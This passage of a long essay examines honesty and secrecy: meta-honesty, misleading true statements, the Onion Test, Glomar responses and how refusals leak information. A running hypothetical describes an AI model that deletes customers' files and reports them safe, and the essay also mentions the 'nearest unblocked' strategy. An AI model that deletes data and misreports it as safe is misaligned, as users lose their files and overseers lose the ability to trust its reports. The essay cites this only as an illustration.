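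Thompson's proposal resembles meta-honesty, since both ask people to be open about a rule while keeping particular facts private. However, Thompson wants the public to help decide the rule, while a meta-honest person chooses her own exceptions and explains them if asked. Thompson's exceptions allow secrecy, but meta-honesty also allows some lies. If a lab has announced that it doesn't publish certain test results, readers know they are missing something, whereas someone whose meta-honest friend lies about hiding a fugitive thinks he has had a full answer.

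Bok discussed the use of unmarked police cars, which falls somewhere between keeping a secret and deceiving. The police deceive speeding drivers, but legislators can debate the practice openly and approve it beforehand, and drivers then know that any car might belong to the police. She thought this made the deception much easier to defend. The practice works because drivers don't need to know which cars to watch for, but a regulator who knew that some unspecified sentence in a safety report might be false would have much less use for the report.

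People may also lose more trust by being open about when they would lie than by being open about keeping secrets. Levine told Hidden Brain that she and a former doctoral student asked participants to judge two people who told the same lie. One had said that lying is always wrong, and the other that it is sometimes wrong. On average, participants thought the first person was more moral and were more willing to trust them, though that person was a hypocrite and many participants themselves believed that lying is sometimes right. Levine thinks they worried that someone who admits to exceptions will make too many. This suggests that being meta-honest could make people trust you less. A researcher who says "I keep some things secret, but I don't lie about them" isn't claiming an exception for lying, so she may not lose trust in this way, though the experiment didn't test that.

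### Three secrets to keep or tell

These arguments imply that withholding information is not deceptive if it meets three conditions. The listener must be able to tell that the speaker withholds this kind of information. She must not be counting on him to take her silence as an answer. And if he is relying on her to tell him, she must let him know that he can't. Even then, she may owe someone a warning, as the man with the poisoned well did.

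**A dangerous biological capability.** Suppose the researcher discovers that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. She doesn't owe the public the details of her tests, because a few readers could use them to kill people and the rest would be no safer for knowing them. A reader of Messinger and Critch's post on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected the whole idea of information too hazardous to share as "arrogant and patronising". That complaint would be fair if the lab thought the public couldn't bear the news, but the lab is worried that a reader might use the details to harm other people.

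She owes much more to those who can reduce the danger. The people deciding whether to release the model and the staff who guard its files need to know what it can do. Someone outside the company, such as a government office, should also know, because everyone inside has some interest in the launch. This is Pozen's point about the lawyers. If only the team that built the model knows about the result, nobody is well placed to say that the team is being careless.

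The public should at least know what kind of information a lab is withholding. A lab could announce that it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, that it doesn't publish the methods or detailed results, and that it reports serious findings to a particular office. People could then ask whether the office is competent, or what counts as serious. "We keep some safety information confidential" would also be true, but it would do little to prepare readers for a serious finding about biological weapons, just as the declaration of war did little to prepare Americans for radiation experiments. The lab also shouldn't publish a summary of the model's risks that leaves out biology, because readers would reasonably assume that it had found nothing there.

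Even a general announcement may be dangerous for a short period, for instance if thieves could still reach the model's files and would learn from it that the files were worth stealing. The lab might then be right to hide the secret's existence for a few weeks while it improves its security. But it should set a date for ending the concealment and share the secret with several kinds of people, including some who would like to see the lab embarrassed. If somebody asks in the meantime, the lab can decline to answer, though this may reveal something.

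**A flaw before a launch.** Now suppose a model due for release in two weeks sometimes deletes a customer's files and reports that they are safe. The researcher's manager asks her to leave this out of the list of known problems that customers will receive. She owes her employer silence about many things, such as how the model works and what the company plans to charge for it. But a list of known problems implies that the company doesn't know of any other serious ones. If she leaves the worst problem off the list, she is helping to make a false statement rather than withholding information as the journalist's caller did.

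The manager might suggest publishing no list and announcing that the company never discusses faults in its products. This might avoid deceiving customers, since they would know that the company withholds such information, but it would still leave them in danger. They can't protect their files from a fault they haven't heard of. The company could prevent most of the harm by telling them not to give the model access to anything they can't replace, and it could do so without revealing a trade secret or explaining what causes the fault.

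Disclosure also has to come before the customers install the model. Pozen counts a secret as deep if the public hears of it only after the decision has been carried out, because by then nobody can influence it. A frank report a month after installation might help the company's reputation, but the customers' files would be gone. If the manager insists, the researcher can refuse to write the list and go to someone with the power to delay the launch. Whether she should also tell people outside the company depends on how much damage the flaw could do and whether anyone inside is likely to act. She should be wary of finding good reasons to keep quiet, since silence would also cause her the least trouble.

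**A colleague's confidence.** The colleague who is thinking of resigning tells the researcher that the reason is his treatment for depression. His manager asks her whether he is all right. She owes her colleague silence because the matter concerns his health and he told her in trust. Bok thought people have their strongest claim to secrecy over such personal matters. The manager would find the information useful for planning, but he has no right to it from her. She owes him only an answer that isn't meant to fool him, such as "You'd have to ask him. I don't pass on what people tell me about themselves." The manager already knows that colleagues confide in each other, so he could have expected her to have secrets of this kind. But she needs to give the same answer about colleagues who are well, or he will soon learn that it means something is wrong.

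Suppose her colleague then admits that for the past month he has been too exhausted to run some of the safety tests, and has recorded them as passed. Other people are relying on those results to decide whether the model is safe to release. Bok valued confidentiality highly, but she thought it could be broken when keeping it would put innocent people at serious risk. The researcher still has obligations to her colleague, so she can give him a day or two to correct the record himself, provided nobody will act on the results before then. If he doesn't, she can report which recorded passes are false and that those tests need to be run again, without mentioning his illness.

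It would have been fairer for her to warn him, before he confided in her, that she couldn't keep quiet about anything affecting the tests. He could then have decided how much to tell her. But he might have told her nothing, and the false results would have stayed in the record.

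## Can people who say only true things still deceive?

When the manager asked the researcher to leave the file-deleting fault off the list of known problems, he wasn't asking her to write a false sentence. Someone who checks only whether each sentence is true could have signed the shortened list with a clear conscience.

### How a true sentence misleads

The easiest way to deceive people with true statements is to choose which truths to tell. Someone selling a car that has failed to start twice this year can tell a buyer only that it started without trouble last week in freezing weather.

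Other true statements mislead by implication. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and telling them as much as they need to know. If her words don't quite answer the question, they look for a meaning that would. Grice's example was a reference letter for a philosophy student that praises only his English and his attendance. The reader reasons that the referee would have praised the student's philosophy if he could, and concludes that it is poor. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, imagines a professor sending such a letter about a brilliant student to drive her out of the profession.

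A US court case involved the same trick. A lawyer asked a witness named Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal one. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that a literally true answer like this isn't perjury, and that it was the lawyer's job to notice that Bronston hadn't answered the question.

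Ambiguous words also help people deceive with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) begins with President Clinton's 1998 interview about Monica Lewinsky. When asked whether he had had a sexual relationship with her, he said "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true.

### Davis's reply to meta-honesty

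Yudkowsky had found that asking whether each sentence was literally true helped him notice his own half-truths. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Zack Davis argues that the question is less strict than it sounds, because even truthful people speak loosely. A member of a study group may say "Look how far we've come today!" after sitting in one room for hours, and nobody is fooled. But someone who says "everybody knows" can make doubters feel that they are alone, and if challenged he can reply that he obviously meant most people. (Davis admits in a footnote that Yudkowsky's question should have caught this one.)

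"Is this literally true?" could mean "Is it true as my listeners will understand it?", which is hard to work out and would rule out a great deal. It could also mean "Can it be read in a way that makes it true?", which rules out very little. Davis so rarely needs to tell an unambiguous lie that he isn't sure he can remember his last one. But he thinks people nearly always speak for some purpose besides informing the listener, if only because they would rather mention truths that make them look good.

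Davis then draws an analogy from AI alignment. Suppose an AI built to make people happy starts giving them heroin, and its designers forbid this. It will probably switch to cocaine, and if they ban every known drug, it may look for new ones. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked" strategy. Davis expects people with a strong motive to deceive and a rule against lying to behave similarly. They will drift towards whatever deception the rule still allows, get better at it with practice, and take pride in their honesty.

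Davis illustrates this with Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government laboratory wants to discredit a new alloy because a private company invented it. The laboratory announces that a crack "may" appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely discount an unknown chemical reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted this statement. The alloy has beaten steel in every test, but his boss expects something damaging. The scientist checks each sentence and finds it literally true. A shrewd reader might conclude that the alloy must be excellent if this is the worst the laboratory can find. Davis thinks the public won't conclude this, because people trust an institution that claims to be scientific.

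Promises of secrecy have the same weakness. In another of his examples, Opal promises Paris not to share "the content" of their conversation, and later decides that she only promised not to quote it word for word. She paraphrases it to other people without naming Paris. Opal may sincerely believe that she has kept her promise, but Paris thought it covered more.

Davis concedes that a ban on lying is most useful between enemies, since an enemy who can only select from true facts will do less damage than one who can make things up. Friends need it less, because each usually benefits when the other knows more. He still thinks Yudkowsky's refinements address only a small part of deception, but admits he has no better theory of honesty.

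One reader replied that Davis and Yudkowsky hardly disagree, since an unusually honest scientist wouldn't have drafted that statement. The reader added that anyone who met the scientist could ask him whether he would write something misleading to please his employer, and interpret the statement accordingly. That might work in private, but newspaper readers can't question him. Also, the promise in *Meta-Honesty* is to be open about when one would lie, and the scientist hasn't lied. The reader's first point is stronger, but it depends entirely on "unusually honest", the least exact part of the code.

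It is also uncertain whether the rule trains people to mislead. Davis argues that it does, using a novel as evidence, and Yudkowsky supports the opposite view with his own experience. The person who practised meta-honesty for four years gave up false excuses and insincere compliments, which counts a little against Davis. But that person had no boss demanding a damaging report, and people who mislead without noticing wouldn't mention it.

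### Is misleading any better than lying?

Most people feel that lying is at least a little worse than misleading someone with a true statement. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler describes Judith, who thinks her brother's cake is disgusting but can't bring herself to tell him so or to say "It's delicious". She tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week, which is true only because the other one was a burnt experiment.

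The philosopher Jonathan Adler defended this feeling in 1997. He argued that a listener misled by an implication has to draw a conclusion of his own, while believing a lie only requires taking the speaker's word for it. Adler found in Kant the idea that rational people are responsible for the conclusions they draw. He also thought that misleading remarks could be useful. In his example, Larry asks Mark where Laura is, not knowing that she and Mark have just separated. Mark truthfully says that she is away on business, which spares both men an awkward moment without what Adler called "the naked transgression of a lie".

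Jennifer Saul disagreed in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), arguing that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. Someone who feels a need to deceive might therefore just as well lie, except in a few special settings such as a courtroom. As Barber reconstructs her argument, a moral difference would have to come from the motive, the outcome or the method. The motive and outcome are the same, and she thinks the choice between a false sentence and a misleading one matters no more than an attacker's choice between a knife and a gun.

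An example from Berstler undermines Adler's point about responsibility. Pam knows that Gertrude always defies warning signs, so she puts some around a dangerous building site, hoping that Gertrude will walk in and break her leg. Gertrude may be foolish to walk in, but Pam is no less to blame. Judith's brother wasn't even foolish, since he understood her remark exactly as she meant him to.

Berstler still thinks lying is worse than misleading. On her view, sentences keep their meanings partly because speakers generally assert them only when they believe them. Everyone benefits from this convention, but a liar doesn't do her share to maintain it. Judith has kept to the convention, because "the best dessert I've had all week" doesn't mean "this tastes good" in English. So there is always one more reason not to lie than not to mislead. But Berstler's argument doesn't show that this reason is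 weighty, and it would matter little to a customer who had lost his files.

Barber instead objects to openly conveying something false, whether in plain words or by a hint. He thinks the method of deception can matter, as it matters whether you get someone's bicycle by asking for it or by taking it at night. If Mark heard worry in Larry's question, then his answer, "away on business", conveyed that all was well and was dishonest. If Mark took it as a simple question about where Laura was, he only let Larry go on believing something false. This distinction seems closer to what people mind about being misled, though often only the speaker knows what he meant to convey, and he can deny it afterwards. Barber compares such a speaker to a shoplifter who drops goods into his bag and says he forgot to pay, and who is no better than one who disables the security tags.

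For people with secrets, it matters more whether listeners will believe them later. *Liar!* (Webber, 2013) argues that lying deserves more condemnation than misleading because the two damage credibility in different ways. According to Barber's summary, a proven liar loses credibility both for what she states and for what she implies, while someone who has only misled may still be reliable in what she states. If so, the literal-truth rule is valuable even when the speaker is evasive, because a careful listener can ignore the hints and ask the direct question, as the lawyer should have done with Bronston. This helps only listeners who get to ask a second question, and it assumes that people who find out they were misled will still trust the speaker's exact words.

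### What misled negotiators thought

Rogers and colleagues tested how people actually react. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and bargained face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned, and the students had instructions to ask about this. Some buyers told the truth, some falsely said they would build homes, and some avoided the question with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

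| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price the seller would take | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| A misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Until the truth came out, all three groups trusted their buyers about equally. Afterwards, trust fell by 1.9 points on the seven-point scale among sellers who had heard a misleading truth and by 2.2 points among those who had heard a lie. Willingness to negotiate with the same buyer in future fell by 2.1 points in both groups. With fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between lying and misleading. But in an online version with 155 people, trust in the misleading buyer was 2.5, much closer to the 2.2 for the liar than to the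 3.5 for the honest buyer. These listeners gave the misleading buyers little credit for having said nothing false, though Webber may still be right about how listeners ought to respond.

In another experiment, buyers who misled sellers judged their own honesty more favorably than the sellers did. The experiment had 98 pairs bargain over the land by online chat, and the researchers told some buyers to mislead with true statements and others to answer honestly. Misleading buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, but the sellers, once they knew the truth, rated it at 2.8. Misleading buyers who closed a deal made $1.6 million more in the game than honest ones, but 15% of all misleading buyers failed to agree on a price, compared with 2% of honest ones. When failed negotiations were included, the two groups made almost the same profit. A fifth of the buyers told to be honest misled the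 seller with true statements anyway.

A further experiment, with 550 people, comes closest to testing Davis's fear. Participants imagined selling a used car to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could admit the problems or lie, and 55% lied. The other group could admit the problems or mention only how well the car ran, and 71% mentioned only how well it ran. They did so even though this gave them a 60% chance of a one-dollar bonus, while lying gave the first group an 80% chance. So more people will deceive if they can do it with the truth. But nobody had all three options, so the experiment doesn't show that people who would otherwise lie switch to misleading truths when a rule forbids lying.

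In the same paper's survey of 184 executives, 52% said they misled people with true statements in at least some of their negotiations, while only 21% said the same of outright lies. These figures warrant caution because one of the paper's authors was Francesca Gino, whose tenure Harvard revoked after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data, three of her four co-authors answered that she had helped collect data for this survey but for none of the experiments. The fourth didn't know. Todd Rogers has posted the survey data for others to examine.

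The researchers always revealed the deception, so the experiments don't measure how often people in ordinary life discover that a true statement misled them. Someone who chooses when to mislead may be caught less often than these buyers were.

### The Onion Test

If listeners resent a misleading truth almost as much as a lie, people who want their trust need a standard that covers both. The onion test from Messinger and Critch does this by allowing each layer to hide things but not to mislead. Critch thinks outer layers become misleading without anyone planning it, as people and institutions gradually drop whatever might offend outsiders and leave it in the inner layers.

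Two of their examples show how the test works. Someone who tells acquaintances he keeps his health information private fails it if they later discover he deals cocaine, because he gave them no hint that he was hiding crimes. Someone who asks "Is it ok if I take notes on our conversation?" fails if he uses the notes to mock the other person in a group chat. He would have passed if he had said he also wanted to share his unfiltered thoughts with colleagues.

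Meta-honesty doesn't require either of these people to volunteer anything. Under the Onion Test, a person must tell others beforehand what kinds of information she withholds, and consider what they will assume if she doesn't tell them.

Messinger and Critch say that passing the test depends partly on what other people expect, so if everyone mocked their acquaintances in group chats, nobody would need a warning. This makes the test vague, because listeners expect different things. One reviewer on LessWrong imagined hearing a friend say that he keeps his finances private, assuming the friend was poor, and repeatedly paying for his dinner. The reviewer might be annoyed to learn that the friend was rich. The friend would have misled the reviewer despite correctly describing the kind of thing he was hiding.

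The test can also be too demanding. A person has to work out, quickly and in conversation, how her words would sound to someone who knew nothing of her secret. Yudkowsky had the same worry about the literal-truth rule. Ordinary kindness may also fail the test. A reader of Messinger and Critch on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that people who spare a friend a painful fact usually give her no idea what sort of fact it is. Messinger uses the test less ambitiously than Critch does. She asks what would shock people if they saw inside her organisation, and then makes sure that it won't.

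### Deep honesty

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have proposed a more ambitious ideal called deep honesty. It means telling people what you actually believe, choosing what to say based on what would help them reach their own view, and letting them decide how to react. Someone who only avoids falsehoods might warn an audience about AI with whichever argument frightens them most, while a deeply honest speaker would give the argument that worries her, even if it was less effective. A deeply honest grant applicant would mention her own doubts about the project.

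The main argument for deep honesty is that listeners know things the speaker doesn't. A manager who hears that a project is in trouble may know of a solution, but an employee who reports only the good news will never find out. Advocates of deep honesty would still withhold information from people who might use it to do harm, and they recommend saying openly when one is avoiding a subject.

Meta-honesty limits what a person may say, but deep honesty also concerns why she says it. Judith's remark about the cake isn't deeply honest, because she chose it to make her listener believe something she didn't believe herself.

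Few people could practice deep honesty all the time, and its advocates don't ask them to. An employee may lose her job for telling her manager what she really thinks of his plan. Honesty can also burden the listener, as when a boss tells a subordinate that he is attracted to her. And it is hard to say what deep honesty requires when a statement has many readers. For example, regulators, customers and thieves all want to know different things about a new model.

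A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check it. The usual advice is to ask yourself whether a remark felt honest, but the buyers who misled people about the land rated their own honesty 5 out of 7. If Yudkowsky is right that people don't notice their own self-serving bias, a misleading remark will often feel honest to the person who benefits from it.

### "We found no evidence"

Suppose the researcher's lab is about to release a model, and she drafts this sentence for its safety report: "We tested whether the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and found no evidence that it could." For the test, two colleagues asked 40 questions in one afternoon. They used a version of the model trained to refuse such requests, and it refused most of them. She thinks a test like this would detect the ability, if the model had it, about one time in ten. A careful test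 would take six weeks and detect it nine times in ten.

Consider a reader who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the model has this ability. If neither test ever raises a false alarm, the chance that it has the ability despite a clean result is:

Careful test: (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 0.04

Afternoon test: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28

The reader should hardly change his mind, but if he assumes that a leading lab tests such things carefully, he will conclude that the danger is about 4%.

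The sentence satisfies the literal-truth rule on the looser of Davis's two readings, because her colleagues did run a test and found nothing. It fails on the stricter reading, because readers will understand "tested" to mean something more thorough.

Under meta-honesty, the promise to be open about lying doesn't apply, because she hasn't told a lie. The remaining test is whether an unusually honest person would publish the sentence. Such a person probably wouldn't if they knew how readers would take it, but a colleague could argue that every lab writes this way and that experts know to ask about the method. They couldn't settle this disagreement using the code.

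The sentence more clearly fails the Onion Test, because a regulator who joined the lab and learned about the afternoon would be shocked. It could instead read, "In a limited test, whose details we are keeping private, we found no evidence that it could." Readers would then know that the test had limits and that the lab was holding something back. It is hard to say whether this version passes, because a reader might take "limited" to mean two weeks with outside experts and be nearly as shocked to learn about the afternoon.

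Even the revised sentence falls short of deep honesty, because she believes the test shows almost nothing and hasn't told anyone. She would have to write something like, "We ran a short test that would probably have missed this ability, so we don't know whether the model has it. A better test will take six weeks. We aren't publishing the questions, because they could help someone make a virus."

This version would also pass the other three standards, and it keeps the dangerous details secret. It might encourage a few malicious people to try the model, which is a reason to finish the better test before the release. Her manager would probably dislike it because readers would ask why the lab wasn't waiting six weeks.

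## How much does a refusal to answer reveal?

The researcher could decline to answer some questions. She would then avoid saying anything misleading, but her listener might infer the answer from her refusal. US government agencies have this problem whenever someone asks them for records about spying, and lawyers and judges have argued about it since the 1970s.

### The first Glomar response

After the truth about the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* came out in March 1975, other stories described how the CIA had tried to talk the press out of publishing it. The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked the CIA for its records of those attempts under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires government agencies to hand over records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies.

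The CIA didn't want to say anything about the ship, even things that weren't embarrassing. David Sharp, who worked on the mission, told Radiolab that the agency wanted to hide both what it had found in the Soviet submarine and what it hadn't. It had learned nothing about the missiles. Admitting this would let the Soviets stop worrying about their warheads, but claiming to have learned something would be a lie. According to the US government's Office of Government Information Services, OGIS (2024), the CIA settled on replying that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that the information existed, but that if it did exist, "hypothetically", it would be classified. The phrase was older than the ship, according to the National Archives' *“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer*, but OGIS says that no agency had previously refused to confirm or deny the existence of records. Lawyers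 now call such a refusal a Glomar response.

Phillippi sued, and the trial judge ruled against her after reading two secret CIA affidavits that her lawyers couldn't see. She appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that has decided many of these cases. She accepted that national security might sometimes justify such a refusal, but argued that the CIA should have to defend this one in public. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), two of the three judges agreed with her. They held that the CIA had to explain its refusal publicly in as much detail as it could, and that she must have a chance to challenge the explanation, before the trial judge could turn to secret evidence.

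The CIA lost the appeal that made its reply famous, though the judges accepted that an agency could give such a reply if it explained why. The case went back to the trial court, but the government soon gave up the refusal. In May 1977 the new Carter administration acknowledged the CIA's role, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in a later ruling, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

### What US courts allow now

Judges today ask whether the agency's reason for refusing is "logical or plausible", and they usually defer to the agency on national security. In the D.C. Circuit's *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), a campaign group asked six agencies for records about the surveillance of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. All six refused to say whether they had such records, and the court upheld the refusals.

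The National Security Agency (NSA) explained why it couldn't say whether it had intelligence on someone, even when it had none. Suppose it said that it had no intelligence on Persons A and B, then declined to answer about Person C. People would conclude that it had intercepted C's communications. Foreign spies would also learn that they could safely talk to A and B.

The group argued that the agencies should at least have searched their files before refusing. The court disagreed because the agencies could never have reported what they found. Skipping the search also has an advantage the court didn't mention. If an official hasn't looked in the files, nothing in them can influence how she words her refusal or how long she hesitates.

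An agency can no longer refuse to confirm or deny that records exist once it has officially acknowledged them, because by then "the secret is out". Under the D.C. Circuit's *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), information counts as officially acknowledged only if it matches what the person is asking for, is just as specific, and was made public by the agency itself or by someone above it, such as the president. Leaks and statements by Congress or unrelated agencies don't count.

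James Connell, a lawyer for a Guantánamo detainee, lost because of this last requirement. A Senate committee had reported that fourteen detainees remained under the CIA's "operational control" after they arrived at Guantánamo in 2006, and Connell asked the CIA for records about this. The CIA released two documents and refused to confirm or deny that it had any others showing a classified connection. Connell argued that it obviously had such records. The judges replied that the phrase was the committee's, not the CIA's, even though the CIA had commented on the report before its release. They cited an earlier case in which the CIA could refuse to say whether it kept a man's records, even though the government's personnel office had told him that it did.

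The CIA lost a 2013 case about drone strikes. The president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all spoken publicly about the strikes, so the D.C. Circuit said it "strains credulity" for the CIA to deny having even an intelligence interest in them.

These rules determine what an agency has to say, not what a sensible person should believe. Anyone who had read the personnel office's letter would have been almost sure that the CIA had the records. The judges answered that only the agency can remove "any lingering doubts". Removing those doubts sometimes harms the agency, but the rule also lets it keep refusing to confirm what everybody knows. A federal appeals court in New York has been willing to consider evidence from other agencies, and the petition in ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to decide between the two approaches.

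The ACLU of D.C., which helped to represent Connell, complains in *Connell v. CIA* that agencies are tempted to abuse the Glomar reply because it lets them defeat a request without arguing about what the documents contain. MuckRock's *Zen and the art of the Glomar rejection* describes a request to the Centers for Disease Control for a list of high-security biological laboratories, in which the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had one. Such a refusal protects very little, since the agency would be expected to have a list, and it makes people more cynical about the next refusal.

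### Calculating the leak

Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 5% chance that the researcher's lab has a model that can break into computer networks, and he asks her about it. Call this starting probability *p*. If the lab has such a model, she refuses to answer with probability *a*. If it doesn't, she refuses with probability *b*. By Bayes' rule, his belief after a refusal should be:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

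The top line counts the cases where there is a secret and she refuses to answer, and the bottom line counts those cases plus the ones where she refuses with nothing to hide.

The researcher never lies and wants to protect the secret, so she always refuses when there is one, and *a* is 1. When there isn't one, she nearly always says "no", but one time in fifty she is too busy to talk, so *b* is 0.02. The journalist's belief after a refusal is then:

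0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.72

She has said nothing about the model, but he has gone from thinking it very unlikely to thinking it probable. If she refused every time, *b* would be 1 and his belief would stay at 5%.

The table shows what she has to give up to achieve this, assuming people ask her 1,000 questions of this kind and 50 of them touch on a real secret.

| Chance of refusing when there is nothing to hide (*b*) | Harmless questions she refuses, out of 950 | Belief in a secret after a refusal |
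|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.21 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.47 | 450 | 10% |
| 1 | 950 | 5% |

By refusing 31 more harmless questions, she lowers the journalist's suspicion from 72% to 50%, but lowering it from 10% to 5% takes another 500 refusals. Whether those extra refusals are worthwhile depends on what the journalist could do with a 10% suspicion. It might be enough for a thief to start probing the lab's network, but not enough for a newspaper to print anything.

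With each of those 950 refusals, she also misses a chance to reassure someone. If people know that she never lies, her "no" lowers the journalist's estimate from 5% to zero. Under a policy of consistent refusal she can't say it, even when a false rumour is frightening the lab's customers and a denial would end it.

Consistent refusal also can't make anyone less suspicious. If the journalist has a good source and starts out 90% sure, he will still be 90% sure after she declines to comment.

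### Too many possible selves

Yudkowsky pointed out in *Meta-Honesty* that if you refused every question about your evenings, you could hardly hold a conversation. He described the general problem in terms of "counterfactual selves", the people you would have been if things had gone differently. For almost any question, one of them would have a reason to hide the answer, so if you tried to protect them all, you could answer almost nothing. Refusing consistently also wouldn't help with the police, who have never met you and don't know that you always refuse.

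He thought it worked for a few narrow kinds of question, such as which submarines carry nuclear weapons, or whether he had secretly written a particular anonymous story. Unlike "What did you do last night?", such questions are easy for a listener to recognize, rarely come up, and can usually be refused without offending anyone or leaving them in difficulty, because most people get along well without the answers.

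### Answers joined by "or"

*Consistent Glomarization should be feasible*, a LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky's claim, proposed a friendlier way to refuse. When a friend asks whether you got to sleep early, you answer that either you did or you would rather not say what you were doing. You give this answer whether or not you have anything to hide, so you can share most of your life without saying anything false.

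This works better than it sounds. Take the friend from earlier, who was probably at home last night (0.80) but may have been at the cinema (0.15), on a private date (0.04) or hiding a fugitive (0.01). Suppose he says "Either I was at home, or I don't want to tell you" if he was at home, and also if he was on the date or with the fugitive. If he was at the cinema, he says "cinema" instead of "home". When you hear the sentence with "home" in it, you can rule out the cinema:

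Home: 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

Something he won't discuss: 0.05 / 0.85 = 0.06

These figures are the same as for a meta-honest friend who would lie about both the date and the fugitive. You learn exactly as much from the friend who refuses to answer, but he hasn't lied. He has also reminded you that he might be hiding something, which addresses Yudkowsky's worry that listeners forget a speaker's exceptions.

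But this works only if he says the whole sentence every time. If he usually says "at home" and adds the "or" once a month, adding it amounts to refusing to answer, and you will notice. The post suggests that close friends could agree to treat every statement about their lives as if it ended with "or I don't want to tell you". That would be far less tiresome, but people would soon stop thinking about the unspoken ending, and a friend who said "at home" while hiding a fugitive would deceive them much as he would have without the agreement.

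One commenter thought people already do something similar through their tone of voice. When his wife was in early pregnancy, a friend at a wedding noticed she wasn't having her usual drink and asked whether she was pregnant. She smiled, said "yep", and took a sip of beer. The friend decided she probably wasn't, and didn't feel betrayed later, because people know not to put much weight on a joke. Her reply was graceful, but it was misleading rather than a refusal, since she told the truth to make her friend believe something false. Another commenter felt they would value a friendship less if it had such a convention.

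### Rolling a die

Another weakness of an "or" answer is that if you find out your friend wasn't at home, you know he was hiding something. As a remedy, the same post suggests that he roll a hundred-sided die every morning. If it comes up 1, or if he did something he wants to conceal, he may lie about the day before. He tells you this rule and then adds, "I did sleep early, thanks for asking."

Suppose he has something to hide on one day in a hundred, and lies whenever his rule allows it. He will lie on about 2% of days, and on half of those days he will have nothing to hide. If you catch him in a lie, there is about a 50% chance that he was hiding something. If he lied only when he had something to hide, you would be certain that he was.

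As a commenter pointed out, someone who has permission to lie loses some credibility even if he never uses it. He also has to tell some lies that protect nothing, which defeats the purpose for anyone who adopted glomarization (refusing to confirm or deny) to avoid lying.

He could instead use the die to decide when to refuse. Then he would never lie, and half of his refusals would be innocent. A commenter objected that somebody who asked him every day would learn that he had nothing to hide on nearly all days. That is true, but most people would be glad for their friends to know it. A more serious objection is that the die helps only if he began rolling it before he had a secret. If he starts the morning after a bank robbery, that is itself evidence. People may also suspect that anybody who uses such a scheme has more to hide than most, which raises *p* for all his answers.

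Other readers defended occasional random refusals, arguing that they only need to create enough doubt to keep the questioner from acting on his suspicion. Whether they do depends on who is asking. A court wouldn't convict someone on a 50% chance of guilt, but most people wouldn't hire a babysitter on those odds.

### A policy announced in advance

*Glomarization FAQ* (2023), a LessWrong post, describes its writer's policy of refusing any question with a possible answer they would want to hide if it were true, whether or not it is true. The writer published it so that when they refuse a question, they can send a link to prove they didn't invent the policy on the spot.

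They admit that they can't refuse every question that might have an incriminating answer, since even "What did you do today?" could in theory have the answer "I stole your car." So they compare how much the truth would hurt them if they had something to hide with how much it would help them if they didn't. If the police ask about a crime, they refuse to answer whether or not they are guilty, because saying no would gain them only a little goodwill if they were innocent, while saying yes might send them to jail if they were guilty. If they win a million-dollar lottery that is closed to Canadians, they will say where they live, because refusing would lose them the prize if they lived elsewhere, while answering would lose them only some privacy if they lived in Canada.

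This is a sensible rule, and it answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Some possible self may prefer that you keep quiet, but that isn't decisive, because that self may have little to lose. But outsiders can't easily predict the result of applying the rule. Two people could read the FAQ and disagree about whether it covers a question about last weekend. If they don't know which questions the writer always refuses, they will go back to guessing what a refusal means.

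The FAQ also suggests that a few random refusals can keep a secret. In its example, someone who robs banks on 1% of days needs to refuse to answer on only 2% of days, or 10% to be extra safe. But if they refuse on 2% of days and rob a bank on half of those, then by the formula a detective who hears a refusal should raise his suspicion from 1% to 50%. If they refuse on 10% of days, his suspicion should rise to 10%. That may be safe enough against a nosy neighbour, but a detective would want to know more. The writer concedes that such a policy puts an upper limit on how often the person using it has something to hide.

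A few months later they added a note saying that the most important part was following through, because they had sometimes been caught up in the moment and told the truth. Such lapses do fairly little damage. If someone who should always refuse answers half of the harmless questions, then *b* is 0.5, and a 5% suspicion rises only to about 10% when they refuse. Lapses are more dangerous when they form a pattern. The note recommends saying, "Oops, I should have been Glomarizing earlier. I'm not discussing this any further." If someone says this just after the questions turn from murder to burglary, the police will conclude that they are hiding a burglary.

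### Why silence unravels

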